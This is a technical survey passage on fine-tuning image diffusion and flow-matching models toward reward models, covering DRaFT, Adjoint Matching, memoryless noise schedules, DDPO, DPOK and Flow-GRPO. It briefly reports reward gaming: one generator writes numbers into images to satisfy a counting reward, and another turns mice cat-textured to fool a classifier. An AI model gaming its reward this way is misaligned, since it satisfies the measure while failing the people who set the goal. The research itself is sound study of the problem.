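Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. Their smaller experiments used 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The reward was the score from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10. A run of 2,000 training steps took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU v4 chips.

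In their best-known result, DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy-gradient method that uses the reward's value but not its gradient. DDPO needed 50,000 reward queries to reach a score of 7.4. Clark and colleagues got this figure from DDPO's developers because the published results came from code with a bug.

The factor is large because a reward's value is one number per image, while its gradient contains a number for every pixel. But it comes from one smooth reward, 45 short prompts and a 2022 model, so it is not a general measure of how the two approaches compare.

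More surprisingly, cutting the chain improved the results as well as saving computation. On the aesthetic reward, performance fell as K rose above 10. The larger experiments, with 10,000 training steps on the HPSv2 preference score, showed the same pattern:

| Method | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
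| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

The exact gradient gave less than half the improvement of the most truncated one. DRaFT-5 finished slightly ahead of DRaFT-1, but Clark and colleagues judged that K = 1 gave the best reward for its computation. They also found that beyond K = 30, the gradient was nearly perpendicular to that of DRaFT-1, so backpropagating through more steps moved the weights in an almost unrelated direction.

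### Why training the last step changes the earlier ones

DRaFT-1 works, which may seem odd because the image is almost complete by the last step. A method that could alter only this step would do little more than retouch the image.

This happens because the sampler calls the same network at every step, with the noise level as one of its inputs, so the LoRA correction learned at t = 1 is also active at t = 50. Clark and colleagues tested this by switching the correction on for only part of the chain. When it was active for just the last two or five steps, the images hardly changed. It had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change them substantially. They also tried the reverse, switching the correction off after the early steps, and found that its early use mattered too.

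So the change spreads to high noise levels by generalisation, with no gradient computed there to ensure that it helps. This works well for preferences such as richer detail or stronger colour, which probably mean something similar at many noise levels, but it is less obviously suited to composition. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched their correction off for ten steps at a time, they found that the early steps mainly govern the image's content and the late steps its fine detail, so the number of apples is presumably fixed early.

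### Reaching the early steps of large models

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to train those early steps in Flux, a 12-billion-parameter flow-matching model. An earlier method, DRTune, already trained them by stopping the gradient at the input of every network call. In the flow-matching formula, this removes ∂v_θ/∂x_s and leaves only the identity, so the product of Jacobians stays at one however long the chain is, but the gradient then ignores how a change at an early step alters the network's later predictions.

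LeapAlign keeps a little of that interaction. It first runs the full sampler without gradients, then picks two random times k > j from the path and pretends that sampling consisted of two big leaps, from x_k to x_j and from x_j to x_0. With noise at time 1 and data at time 0, the gradient is

∂x_0/∂θ = −j ∂v(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j) ∂v(x_k)/∂θ + j(k − j) [∂v(x_j)/∂x_j] ∂v(x_k)/∂θ

The first two terms are the direct effects of the weights on each leap. The third, which contains the only Jacobian, is the effect of the first leap on the second. Memory stays constant because only two network calls carry gradients. Big leaps would produce poor images, so in the forward pass LeapAlign substitutes the latents that the full sampler reached, and the reward network scores the actual final image.

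After 300 iterations on 16 GPUs, the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.308 to 0.409, compared with 0.388 for DRTune and about 0.385 for ReFL and DRaFT-LV. The interaction term accounts for little of this gain. Liang and colleagues got the best result by scaling the term to 0.3 of its size, but deleting it still gave 0.406.

Two months later, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, put all these methods into one framework and added three of their own. The simplest, FlowBP-Sparse, replays the full path from stored velocities but recomputes a few randomly chosen ones with gradients. It drops every interaction between steps, so its gradient is just

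∂x_0/∂θ = −Σ_i h_i ∂v(x_i)/∂θ

summed over the chosen steps, where h_i is the size of step i. FlowBP-Bridge adds one scaled interaction between two halves of the path. FlowBP-Lagrange is LeapAlign with more accurate leaps, each built from several velocities instead of one. All models in the comparison below started from FLUX.1-dev and trained on HPSv2.1. The last two columns give the share of correct images in the counting and position tasks of GenEval, a benchmark that checks such details with an object detector.

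| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.302 | 22.59 | 70.3% | 17.8% |
| ReFL | 0.393 | 23.69 | 71.9% | 22.3% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.390 | 23.63 | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| DRTune | 0.392 | 23.67 | 72.8% | 20.8% |
| LeapAlign | 0.406 | 23.62 | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| FlowBP-Sparse | 0.408 | 23.75 | 73.1% | 22.0% |
| FlowBP-Bridge | 0.412 | 23.80 | 70.9% | 27.3% |
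| FlowBP-Lagrange | 0.413 | 23.78 | 71.9% | 23.8% |

ReFL, from 2023, achieves 82% of the best HPSv2.1 gain in the table, and 89% and 92% on the two other models that Wang and colleagues tested. FlowBP-Sparse, which uses no Jacobians, beats LeapAlign on HPSv2.1 and PickScore for all three models. The long product of Jacobians that makes the exact gradient so demanding to compute therefore seems to add very little in practice.

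Wang and colleagues modified ReFL and DRTune to score the actual generated image instead of a one-step estimate of it, and changed nothing else. Every metric improved, though HPSv2.1 rose by less than 0.01.

The counting column is discouraging for the company that wants three apples, because the methods designed to reach the early steps show no advantage there. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, has the highest score. Each figure is based on about 320 images, so differences of two or three points may well be due to chance. In Liang and colleagues' own test, DRaFT-LV also scored higher than LeapAlign on counting, 74% to 73%, while a policy-gradient method reached 80% with the same reward and prompts. Early-step training did somewhat better on position, where LeapAlign reached 30% in that test and DRaFT-LV 24%.

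In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) discard the Jacobians in a different way. They compute the reward gradient at the finished image and use it as the training signal at the noisy steps, which they also weight more heavily than earlier methods did. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, the reward rose faster than with methods that score one-step guesses.

### Video and few-step models

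All of these drawbacks are worse for video. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (2024) applied the basic method to video models, but the reward network usually needs pixels, so the gradient has to pass through the decoder for every frame. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* that this frequently exhausts GPU memory. Rewards on nearly finished frames also come too late to affect the motion, which forms early in sampling.

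Mi and colleagues therefore built a reward network that reads noisy latents directly. It has the first eight blocks of a video generator and a small scoring head on top. They trained it on videos that annotators had labelled as having good or bad motion, adding a random amount of noise each time. It matched the annotators' labels 85% of the time, compared with 79% for an existing reward model that works on pixels.

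The labels describe the finished video, so the network learns the log-odds that a noisy video will turn out well. These log-odds are closely related to the value function when the target is the base distribution conditioned on a good label.

Fine-tuning then resembles ReFL without the prediction of a clean image. The sampler runs without gradients to a random time, takes one step with gradients, and the network scores the noisy result. This method can train any step and needs no decoder. On Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video model, training was at least 1.4 times faster than with ReFL on decoded frames.

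Single-step gradients have also remained popular for large image models. *CRAFT* (2026), which teaches a generator to reproduce particular people or objects, uses ReFL with LoRA, citing its memory use and stability. Part of CRAFT's reward comes from the generator's own attention maps, so a differentiable reward need not come from a separate image-scoring network.

Few-step models avoid most of this difficulty. Over four steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to only 1.46, and storing all the activations takes four times the memory of one step instead of 50 times. *Hyper-SD* (2024) used ReFL while distilling a generator into a few-step version, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists several similar attempts. Liang and colleagues consider this case less important, on the grounds that few-step models still produce worse images than many-step models, but companies that need fast generation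 may disagree.

### Maximising the reward instead of tilting

All these methods, as usually run, maximise the average reward with no KL term, so their target is not a tilted distribution. The stopping point, rather than α, determines how far the model moves from the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution is a standard normal, the reward is the number itself, and training can only shift the mean. The gradient is then always 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean reaches 4 after 400 updates, and the model matches the tilted distribution for α = 0.25. After 4,000 updates the mean is 40. In this simple case the model passes through the tilted distributions as it trains, but a real generator has millions of trainable weights and is not constrained to do so.

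Developers restrain the training in several ways. Clark and colleagues applied weight decay, which pulls the LoRA correction towards zero. They also tried a KL penalty, computed only at the last denoising step, but found that shrinking the LoRA correction after training worked better. Mi and colleagues alternated reward updates with ordinary training on a curated set of videos, which pulls the model towards those videos rather than towards its own earlier outputs.

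Liang and colleagues use a loss of max(0, 0.55 − r), so an image scoring above 0.55 contributes no gradient. Their fine-tuned model averages 0.41, so the threshold probably affected few images. None of these measures makes the tilted distribution the optimum.

Limiting the optimisation matters here because following the gradient exploits a reward network's weaknesses as efficiently as its strengths. *Advantage Weighted Matching* lists a higher risk of reward gaming among the approach's inherent drawbacks. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by rewarding a generator when a classifier classified its images of mice as cats. The generated animals kept the shape of mice but took on the texture of cats.

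Adding a proper KL penalty would not be enough to make the truncated methods produce the tilted distribution, which requires a correction of (1/α)∇V_t to the score at every noise level. Lee and colleagues rewrite DRaFT, DRaFT-K and ReFL as methods for learning this correction. In DRaFT-K, the estimated correction is zero at every step before the last K. In ReFL, it is computed from the one-step guess x̂_0, and its bias grows with the noise. Any correction a DRaFT-1 model applies at high noise comes only from sharing weights with the last step, and there is no reason for it to equal the one that tilting requires.

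## Training toward the exact tilted distribution

Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward usually doesn't train a diffusion model toward the exact tilted distribution. That distribution is the only maximiser when the penalty measures the divergence between distributions of finished images. In practice developers penalise the divergence over the whole denoising path, which changes the optimum with most samplers.

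The starting noise causes this problem. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that the same penalty works as intended for language models because they don't start from a random noise vector.

### Why the path penalty misses the target

The base model and the fine-tuned model draw x_T from the same Gaussian, and training changes only the steps that follow. The penalty therefore compares the two models separately for each starting noise:

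KL over paths = E_{x_T} [ KL( q(path | x_T) ‖ p_base(path | x_T) ) ]

This splits the training problem into many small ones, one per starting noise. Each has the same form as the original problem for finished outputs, so its solution is also a tilt, but only of the paths that begin at that noise:

q*(path | x_T) = p_base(path | x_T) exp(r(x_0)/α) / Z(x_T)

Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r(x_0)/α) over the outputs that the base sampler reaches from x_T. Averaging over all starting noises gives the distribution of finished outputs:

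q*(x_0) = p_base(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α) · E[1/Z(x_T) | x_0]

The last factor causes the bias. The tilted distribution divides every output's probability density by the same constant Z, but here the divisor Z(x_T) depends on the starting noise. High-reward outputs tend to come from starting noises with a large Z(x_T), so dividing by it cancels part of the increase from the exponential.

Suppose a model has two equally likely starting noises and two possible outputs, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1. At α = 1, the tilted distribution gives B a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 73%. With a noiseless sampler, the base model always turns one starting noise into A and the other into B. Changing the output for either noise incurs an infinite penalty, because the base model never produces the new output from that noise. The fine-tuned model can therefore only copy the base model, so B stays at 50%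 for every α.

Adding fresh noise during sampling makes the output depend less on the starting noise. The table gives B's share after ideal penalised training at α = 1.

| Chance that a starting noise leads to its usual output | Share of B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 73% |

A smaller α would compensate in this example, but only because there are just two outputs. Suppose that one starting noise leads to A or B with equal chance, and the other always leads to a third output C, whose reward is 1, the same as B's. The base model makes C twice as often as B, and every tilted distribution keeps that ratio because the two rewards are equal. Penalised training at α = 1 changes the ratio, giving 50% for C and 37% for B.

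### Learning a new distribution for the starting noise

One remedy is to train the distribution of the starting noise x_T too. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) optimises it together with the sampling steps, with a KL penalty on both. The best starting distribution is the usual Gaussian multiplied by Z(x_T)/Z, which exactly cancels the bias. In the 90% row of the table, the starting noise that favours B would be drawn 68% of the time instead of 50%, giving B its correct share of 73%.

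Uehara and colleagues also prove that the path leading to a given finished output has the same distribution before and after this fine-tuning, so training changes only how often each output appears. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the theory more rigorously and extends it to divergences other than KL.

However, nobody can sample from the new starting distribution directly, so it needs its own auxiliary model, which has to be kept with the generator afterwards. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the work of tilting from the image to the noise. Uehara and colleagues say that their method does not suit purely noiseless models, and most flow-matching models normally run without noise.

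### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the Gaussian starting noise but make the finished output independent of it. Every x_T then leads to the same distribution of outputs, so Z(x_T) equals Z and the bias disappears. They call such a sampler memoryless, and the last row of the table shows this case.

For the linear flow, their memoryless schedule is σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t, with time running from noise at 0 to data at 1. With noise at 1 and data at 0, as here, it becomes

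σ(t)² = 2t / (1 − t)

and one sampling step of size h is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h [2v(x_t, t) + x_t/(1 − t)] + √h σ(t) z

where z is a fresh Gaussian draw. The variance σ² is infinite at t = 1, 18 at t = 0.9, 2 at t = 0.5 and zero at t = 0. Early in sampling the noise scrambles everything, and near the end it leaves the image alone.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) explains where this schedule comes from. Every noise level gives a sampler with the right distribution at each time, but only this schedule reverses the noising process path by path. Noising an image completely leaves noise that is independent of the image, so in the exact reversal the starting noise is also independent of the generated image.

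When the data are single numbers from a standard normal distribution, the memoryless sampler produces finished numbers that depend little on their early noisy values. The correlation between the noisy number and the finished one is only 0.11 at t = 0.9 and rises to 0.71 at t = 0.5.

The DDPM sampler is already memoryless, except for the small trace of the image that remains at its highest noise level. DDIM without fresh noise and the standard flow-matching sampler are not, so they have to be made memoryless for fine-tuning.

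### Why any sampler works after training

Adding even more noise would also make the output independent of the starting point, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that training must use exactly the schedule above for users to be able to choose their own sampler later.

The reason is a matter of matching two coefficients. Write σ_m² for the memoryless variance. In a sampler with variance σ², the score enters each step with weight (σ² + σ_m²)/2. Ideal penalised training changes the step by σ²∇V_t/α, where V_t is the value function under that sampler. The change that the network learns in its score is therefore

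[2σ² / (σ² + σ_m²)] · ∇V_t/α

The score of the tilted distribution contains the full ∇V_t/α, so the fraction multiplying this term must be 1. This happens only when σ² equals the memoryless variance σ_m². The fraction is 2/3 at half that variance and zero without noise. Lee and colleagues derive the same condition from their own framework.

With the memoryless schedule, the network learns the true score of the noised tilted distribution at every noise level. Any sampler that starts from Gaussian noise and uses the true score draws from the tilted distribution, so the company can fine-tune with heavy noise and then generate images without adding any. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that a model trained with another schedule must always use that schedule.

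Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the alternative by training a text-to-image model with constant noise, σ = 1. Its average on ImageReward, the reward it trained on, was 0.01, against 0.88 with the memoryless schedule, when each model sampled with the noise it had trained with. (The paper also lists scores for the constant-noise model when sampled without noise. Four of them match a different run to the last digit, so they are probably a copying error.)

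### Fine-tuning as a control problem

The right schedule makes the target correct, but something still has to find it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use stochastic optimal control, the theory of steering a random process at the lowest cost. The control u(x_t, t) is a push that adds hσ(t)u to each step of the base sampler. The problem is to choose u to maximise

J(u) = E[r(x_0)] − (α/2) E ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt

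The integral of ½‖u‖² is the KL divergence over paths. Given the same x_t, the next sample is Gaussian with variance hσ² under both models, and the two means are hσ‖u‖ apart. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, or h‖u‖²/2. Adding up the steps gives the integral.

The control doesn't need a network of its own. If v_θ is the fine-tuned velocity and v_base the original one, then

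u = (2/σ(t)) (v_base − v_θ)

and the optimal control is u* = σ(t)∇V_t/α.

One standard way to solve the problem is to differentiate J through the whole sampler, but this brings back the long product of Jacobians and is often unstable. Another is to regress the network onto an estimate of u*. This is a well-behaved least-squares problem, but the estimate is valid only with importance weights, whose variance grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method is useless for images.

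### Adjoint Matching step by step

Adjoint Matching, the algorithm that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose, keeps the regression and needs no weights. One training iteration for a flow-matching model goes as follows:

1. Run the current fine-tuned sampler with memoryless noise and without gradients, storing every noisy sample x_t.
2. Compute the reward gradient at the finished sample, g_0 = ∇r(x_0)/α.
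3. Carry this vector back toward the noise, through the steps of the base model:

   g_t = J_tᵀ g_{t−h}, where J_t = I − h [2 ∂v_base/∂x + I/(1 − t)]

4. Adjust the weights θ to reduce

   L(θ) = Σ_t ‖(2/σ(t)) (v_base(x_t, t) − v_θ(x_t, t)) − σ(t) g_t‖²

   treating x_t and g_t as fixed numbers.

Then the next iteration draws new paths from the updated model. The vector g_t is the lean adjoint. ("Adjoint" is the control-theory name for a gradient that one carries backward along a path.)

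For given paths, the loss is smallest when

v_θ(x_t, t) = v_base(x_t, t) − [t/(1 − t)] E[g_t | x_t]

Different paths through the same noisy sample x_t end in different images and give different gradients. The regression averages these gradients, just as a denoising network averages over the clean images that could have produced x_t. At the optimum, this average is ∇V_t/α, the correction that had no usable formula.

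One can check this by hand when the base distribution is a standard normal and the reward is the number itself. The base velocity is then linear in x, so every path brings back the same vector:

g_t = (1/α) (1 − t) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

That is 1/α at t = 0.5 and 0.12/α at t = 0.9, which exactly equals ∇V_t/α. A single path would be enough to find this value. With a real generator, the gradients differ between paths, and the network has to average them over many iterations.

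Step 3 contains the same kind of Jacobian product as backpropagation through sampling, but the steps belong to the frozen base model and the gradient with respect to the weights never passes through the chain. Each x_t contributes its own term to the loss, and a GPU can process these terms in parallel. The reward must still be differentiable, as it must for DRaFT.

### What the lean adjoint leaves out

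The full adjoint a_t is the gradient, with respect to x_t, of everything that is still to come on the path: the final reward divided by α, minus the remaining control cost ½∫‖u‖² dt. To compute it, one has to differentiate through the fine-tuned sampler. Compared with the lean version, its backward equation has an extra term at each time:

(∂u/∂x)ᵀ (σ a_t − u)

The lean adjoint drops this term, which avoids computing the Jacobian of the control. The optimal control at x_t is the average of σa_t over the paths through x_t, so at the optimum the bracket averages to zero. The dropped term therefore contributes only noise there, and removing it leaves the average unchanged.

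This shows that the optimum is still an optimum after the change. It remains to rule out new false optima. Suppose training has settled at a control û, so that û is the average of σg_t at every noisy sample. The bracket, with g_t in place of a_t, then also averages to zero at û, so adding the missing term back to the equation for the average of g_t doesn't alter it. With that term included, it is the equation for the average of the full adjoint. That equation has only one solution, so the two averages are equal and û also satisfies the condition for the full adjoint. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that only the optimal control satisfies this condition.

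Before training reaches the optimum, the gradient of the lean loss differs from the gradient of the penalised reward. The theorem establishes where training can settle, but not whether a network with limited capacity will get there or how long this would take.

The omission seems to help a good deal in practice. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' experiments, the full adjoint was much larger than the lean one, and they had to set the clipping threshold for the full adjoint's loss a thousand times higher. They think this difference in size is a big reason the lean version trains better.

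### How exact the result is in practice

The proof assumes a perfectly trained base model and infinitely small steps. In a one-dimensional example from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the memoryless method converges to the tilted distribution, but a method with constant noise does not. Their image experiments differ from the theory in several ways.

The number of sampling steps matters even before fine-tuning. With 40 steps, the number used in training, the base model averages −1.38 on ImageReward under memoryless noise and −0.92 without noise. With 100 steps, both averages are −0.88. So at 40 steps, training starts from a worse distribution than the one users see, although the two are identical in theory.

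The schedule itself needs a repair, because σ is infinite at t = 1. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues use

σ(t)² = 2(t + h) / (1 − t + h), with h = 1/40

which is 82 at the start. The offset in the denominator is unavoidable, but the one in the numerator is a choice. It roughly doubles the variance at the last step, from 0.05 to 0.10, and gives the network more room to move away from the base model near the finished image. They acknowledge that the theory forbids this and kept it because training went substantially faster. They also replace the last noisy step with a noiseless one before computing the reward gradient, since leftover noise in the image would distort it. This second change vanishes as the steps get smaller.

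Each iteration trains on 20 of the 40 steps, always including the last ten. This is probably harmless in itself, because each noise level has its own regression target, which doesn't change when the level is trained on less often. But in a network with shared weights, the levels trained on most often will have more influence on the fit.

Clipping is more serious. The lean adjoint grows roughly exponentially back toward the noise, much like DRaFT's exploding gradients, and σ(t) is also largest there. The loss is therefore capped, and terms above the cap contribute no gradient. Only about a quarter of the terms from the first ten steps fall below the cap. The average therefore excludes the largest gradients, so at high noise the network no longer learns the mean that the theorem requires.

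The biggest gap concerns α. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiply ImageReward by a factor λ of up to 12,500, which means α = 0.00008 in ImageReward points. The average reward of a tilted distribution is at least α log Z, so at this α it is no more than about 0.001 below the score that one base image in a million reaches. Their model averaged about 0.8, while DRaFT-1 reached 1.25 in the same experiments, so their model very probably stopped well short of its nominal target.

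In these runs λ seems to act more as a setting for the strength of training than as 1/α. Raising it from 1,000 to 12,500 lifted the HPSv2 score only from 23.3 to 24.5, with the base model at 17.9. A complete tilt at such a small α might well be full of artefacts, so falling short of it doesn't make the method a bad one. But the method is exact only at its optimum, and the finished model may not have the tilted distribution for the α that the practitioner set.

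### Reaching the same target more cheaply

Later work has mostly tried to cut the cost of the two long passes, sampling with many noisy steps and carrying the gradient back through the base network. Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, remove both by changing the point of reference. The tilted distribution is a tilt of the base model by r/α, but it is equally a tilt of a plain Gaussian by

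r(x)/α + log p_base(x) − log p_Gauss(x)

since p_Gauss cancels. They therefore steer a simple linear process, whose uncontrolled output is Gaussian noise, and move everything the base model knows into the reward. The Jacobian of a linear step is a multiple of the identity, so carrying the gradient back to any noise level takes a single multiplication.

The noisy samples also take little compute to produce. The fine-tuned model generates an image in a few noiseless steps, and training then adds noise to it. This relies on a property that Uehara and colleagues proved for their own method, which is that at the optimum, the paths leading to a given image have the same distribution as in the base model.

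Shin and colleagues prove that their method and Adjoint Matching have the same ideal result. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their method converged up to four times faster. After training on a mix of three rewards, it scored higher than Adjoint Matching on ImageReward (0.98 against 0.83) and slightly lower on PickScore (22.93 against 23.06).

It also makes approximations. The new reward contains the gradient of log p_base at the clean image, where the network's estimates are unreliable, so Shin and colleagues estimate the gradient at a noisier version of the image, which introduces some bias. The shortcut of adding noise to finished images is exact only once training reaches the optimum, and they say that convergence is not guaranteed in general.

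Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, avoid the control problem altogether. They split the tilt into N small ones. For a small tilt, the change in the score is approximately

(1/(Nα)) Cov( ∇log p(x_t | x_0), r(x_0) )

where the covariance runs over the clean samples that could lie behind x_t under the current model. Estimating it requires only the value of the reward. The method generates samples, adds noise to them, trains the network on the corrected score and repeats. The samples' starting noise never enters the formula, so it cannot cause a bias. So far the evidence is a single test on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where errors have little chance to build up over the N rounds.

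Larger algorithms also use Adjoint Matching as a component. For example, *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026) uses it, with the memoryless schedule, as the inner fine-tuning routine.

### Giving up the exact tilt

Some researchers give up the guarantee to avoid the very large early noise. Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, run the sampler without noise. A KL penalty would then be infinite for any change in velocity, as in the example with two starting noises, so they penalise the size of that change, which stays finite. They state that the result is not the exponential tilt, but they report much faster convergence.

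They also carry the gradient back through only the last few steps. For FLUX.2-Klein, a flow-matching model with 4 billion parameters, this cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. They justify this partly with a one-dimensional calculation in which the optimal push is strongest late in sampling, but that holds only when the noise has a larger variance than the data. With equal variances, the same formula puts the peak exactly halfway through sampling, so the calculation only weakly supports training just the last few steps.

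Beyler and Bach object that training changes the early steps even when they are left out of the loss, as it did with DRaFT-1.

Beyler and Bach depart from the exact tilt because it can change the proportions of different kinds of output. For example, a base distribution on the plane might have two equally likely bumps centred on the horizontal axis, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The reward is −y²/2, where y is the height relative to the axis. Both centres have the same reward, but the wide bump has more points far from the axis, where the reward is lower. Exact tilting at α = 0.25 narrows both bumps vertically, but it also raises the narrow bump's share to 61% and cuts the wide one's to 39%. Similarly, tilting a generator of handwritten digits towards brighter images may produce more eights, because eights are brighter on average.

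Their remedy is to multiply the control cost by a weight w(t) that is large at high noise. The early steps mainly determine an image's content, so the weight penalises changes to the digit more than changes to its brightness. They prove that this is equivalent to adding KL penalties on the early parts of the path, and the method requires no more computation than Adjoint Matching.

In tests on Gaussian mixtures and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the weighting gave a better trade-off between reward and balance. It would suit a company that wants sharper photographs and watercolours in the same proportions as before, but it looks less suitable for one that wants images of three apples, because the number of apples is part of an image's content.

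## Fine-tuning with rewards that have no gradient

DRaFT and Adjoint Matching both require the gradient of the reward, which measures how the reward changes when a pixel changes. Many useful rewards don't provide this gradient. An object detector returns a whole number of apples, a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) returns a sentence, and a customer either clicks on a picture or doesn't. Training can then use only the value of the reward for each generated image.

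Policy gradient methods use the reward values to make the sampling steps that produced high-scoring images more likely. Other methods train the generator on its own images and give more weight to those with higher rewards.

### Policy gradients

The expected reward depends on the weights only through the probabilities of the images, so its gradient is

∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[r(x_0) ∇_θ log p_θ(x_0)]

The derivative acts on the probability and never on the reward, so a yes-or-no reward works as well as a smooth one. The difficulty is log p_θ(x_0), which is intractable for a diffusion model. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by using the probability of the whole sampling path. In their method, DDPO, each denoising step is an action: given x_t, the sampler draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ_θ(x_t, t) and variance σ_t².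 The reward arrives after the last step, and the gradient becomes

∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[r(x_0) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

where the average runs over paths from the current model. This is the exact gradient of the expected reward for the sampler in use.

The log probability of a step is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant, and x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the fresh noise at that step. If an image turns out well, the update moves each predicted mean in the direction of the noise that the sampler drew. Most of that noise is unrelated to the reward, so the useful directions emerge only on average over many images. The advantage is that no gradient passes from one step to another, so the update contains no product of Jacobians.

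Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, but it can greatly reduce the noise. If all images score between 20 and 22, the raw formula reinforces good and bad ones almost equally. Black and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean for each prompt and divide by a running standard deviation to get the advantage A.

**Importance weights** allow several updates on the same batch of images. After the first update, the images come from an older model, p_old, so the trainer multiplies each step's term by

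ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t)

A step that the new model is twice as likely to take counts double. The correction is incomplete, because it ignores changes in how often the model reaches x_t in the first place, so the two models have to stay close. **Clipping** limits how far they drift apart by maximising

min(ρ_t A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The gradient is zero once ρ_t exceeds 1 + ε for an image with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for one with a negative advantage. Black and colleagues made four updates per batch of 256 images and needed ε = 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that with a single update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

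The main DDPO experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards: small file size after JPEG compression, large file size after JPEG compression, and the LAION aesthetic score. The prompts were names of animals. With up to 50,000 reward queries, DDPO scored higher on all three than training on reward-weighted images. For the prompt "wolf", the aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 queries.

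Another reward was the text similarity between the prompt and a description of the image written by the vision-language model LLaVA. The base model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have given it no signal to learn from. It improved on that prompt because it was also learning from other animals and activities.

Rewards for counting worked less well. When Black and colleagues used LLaVA to reward images with the right number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

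DDPO has no KL term, so its optimum is the reward maximum. Black and colleagues judged by eye when the images began to deteriorate, and stopped each run at the last checkpoint before that.

It is also unclear how well DDPO works on varied prompts. Anil and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2 with VQAScore, a 0-to-100 measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and the score fell from 66.9 to 65.7. DDPO was a baseline for their own method, but they did try to improve it with different hyperparameters, a KL penalty and per-prompt advantages, none of which made a significant difference.

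### The KL term in DPOK

*DPOK* (2023) adds the KL penalty over the denoising path, computed as a sum of the divergences at each step:

E[r(x_0)] − α Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ‖ p_base(x_{t−1} | x_t))]

As before, the starting noise biases the optimum unless the sampler is memoryless.

The gradient given in *DLPO* (2024) introduces another error. It includes how the weights affect the KL penalty at each noisy image, but not how they affect the penalty by changing which noisy images the model reaches. The update for each step therefore accounts for the reward from later steps but not for their KL penalty.

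Suppose the first step leads to L or R with equal chance. From L, the base model produces output A (reward 0) or B (reward 2) with equal chance. From R, it always produces C (reward 1). At α = 1, the tilted distribution gives C a probability of 39%, but training with the incomplete gradient gives it 32%. Training favours L too much because the first step's update ignores the KL penalty for favouring B later. Subtracting the whole path's log-probability ratio from the reward before computing the policy gradient would correct this. DPOK's optimum is therefore related to the tilted distribution but generally differs from it.

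DPOK trained a separate model for each prompt in most of its experiments, with ImageReward as the reward. Black and colleagues trained one DDPO model on four of the prompts, without a KL penalty, and it scored higher than DPOK on all four after 20,000 queries. The hyperparameters also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the penalty. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the DDPO model's aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 queries, a sign that it was overfitting to ImageReward.

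### Comparing images in a group

GRPO, a policy-gradient method from language-model training, generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to flow-matching models. An image's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

For counting, they use a reward with partial credit. If the prompt asks for three apples and the image has n, the reward is 1 − |n − 3|/3. A group of four images might look like this:

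| Apples in the image | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Every step on an image's path gets that image's advantage. Training reinforces the image with four apples, even though the count is wrong, because its reward is above the group average. Once the model usually gets the count right, a group might consist of images with 3, 3, 3 and 4 apples. The correct images then have an advantage of 0.58 each, and the one with four apples has −1.73. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group.

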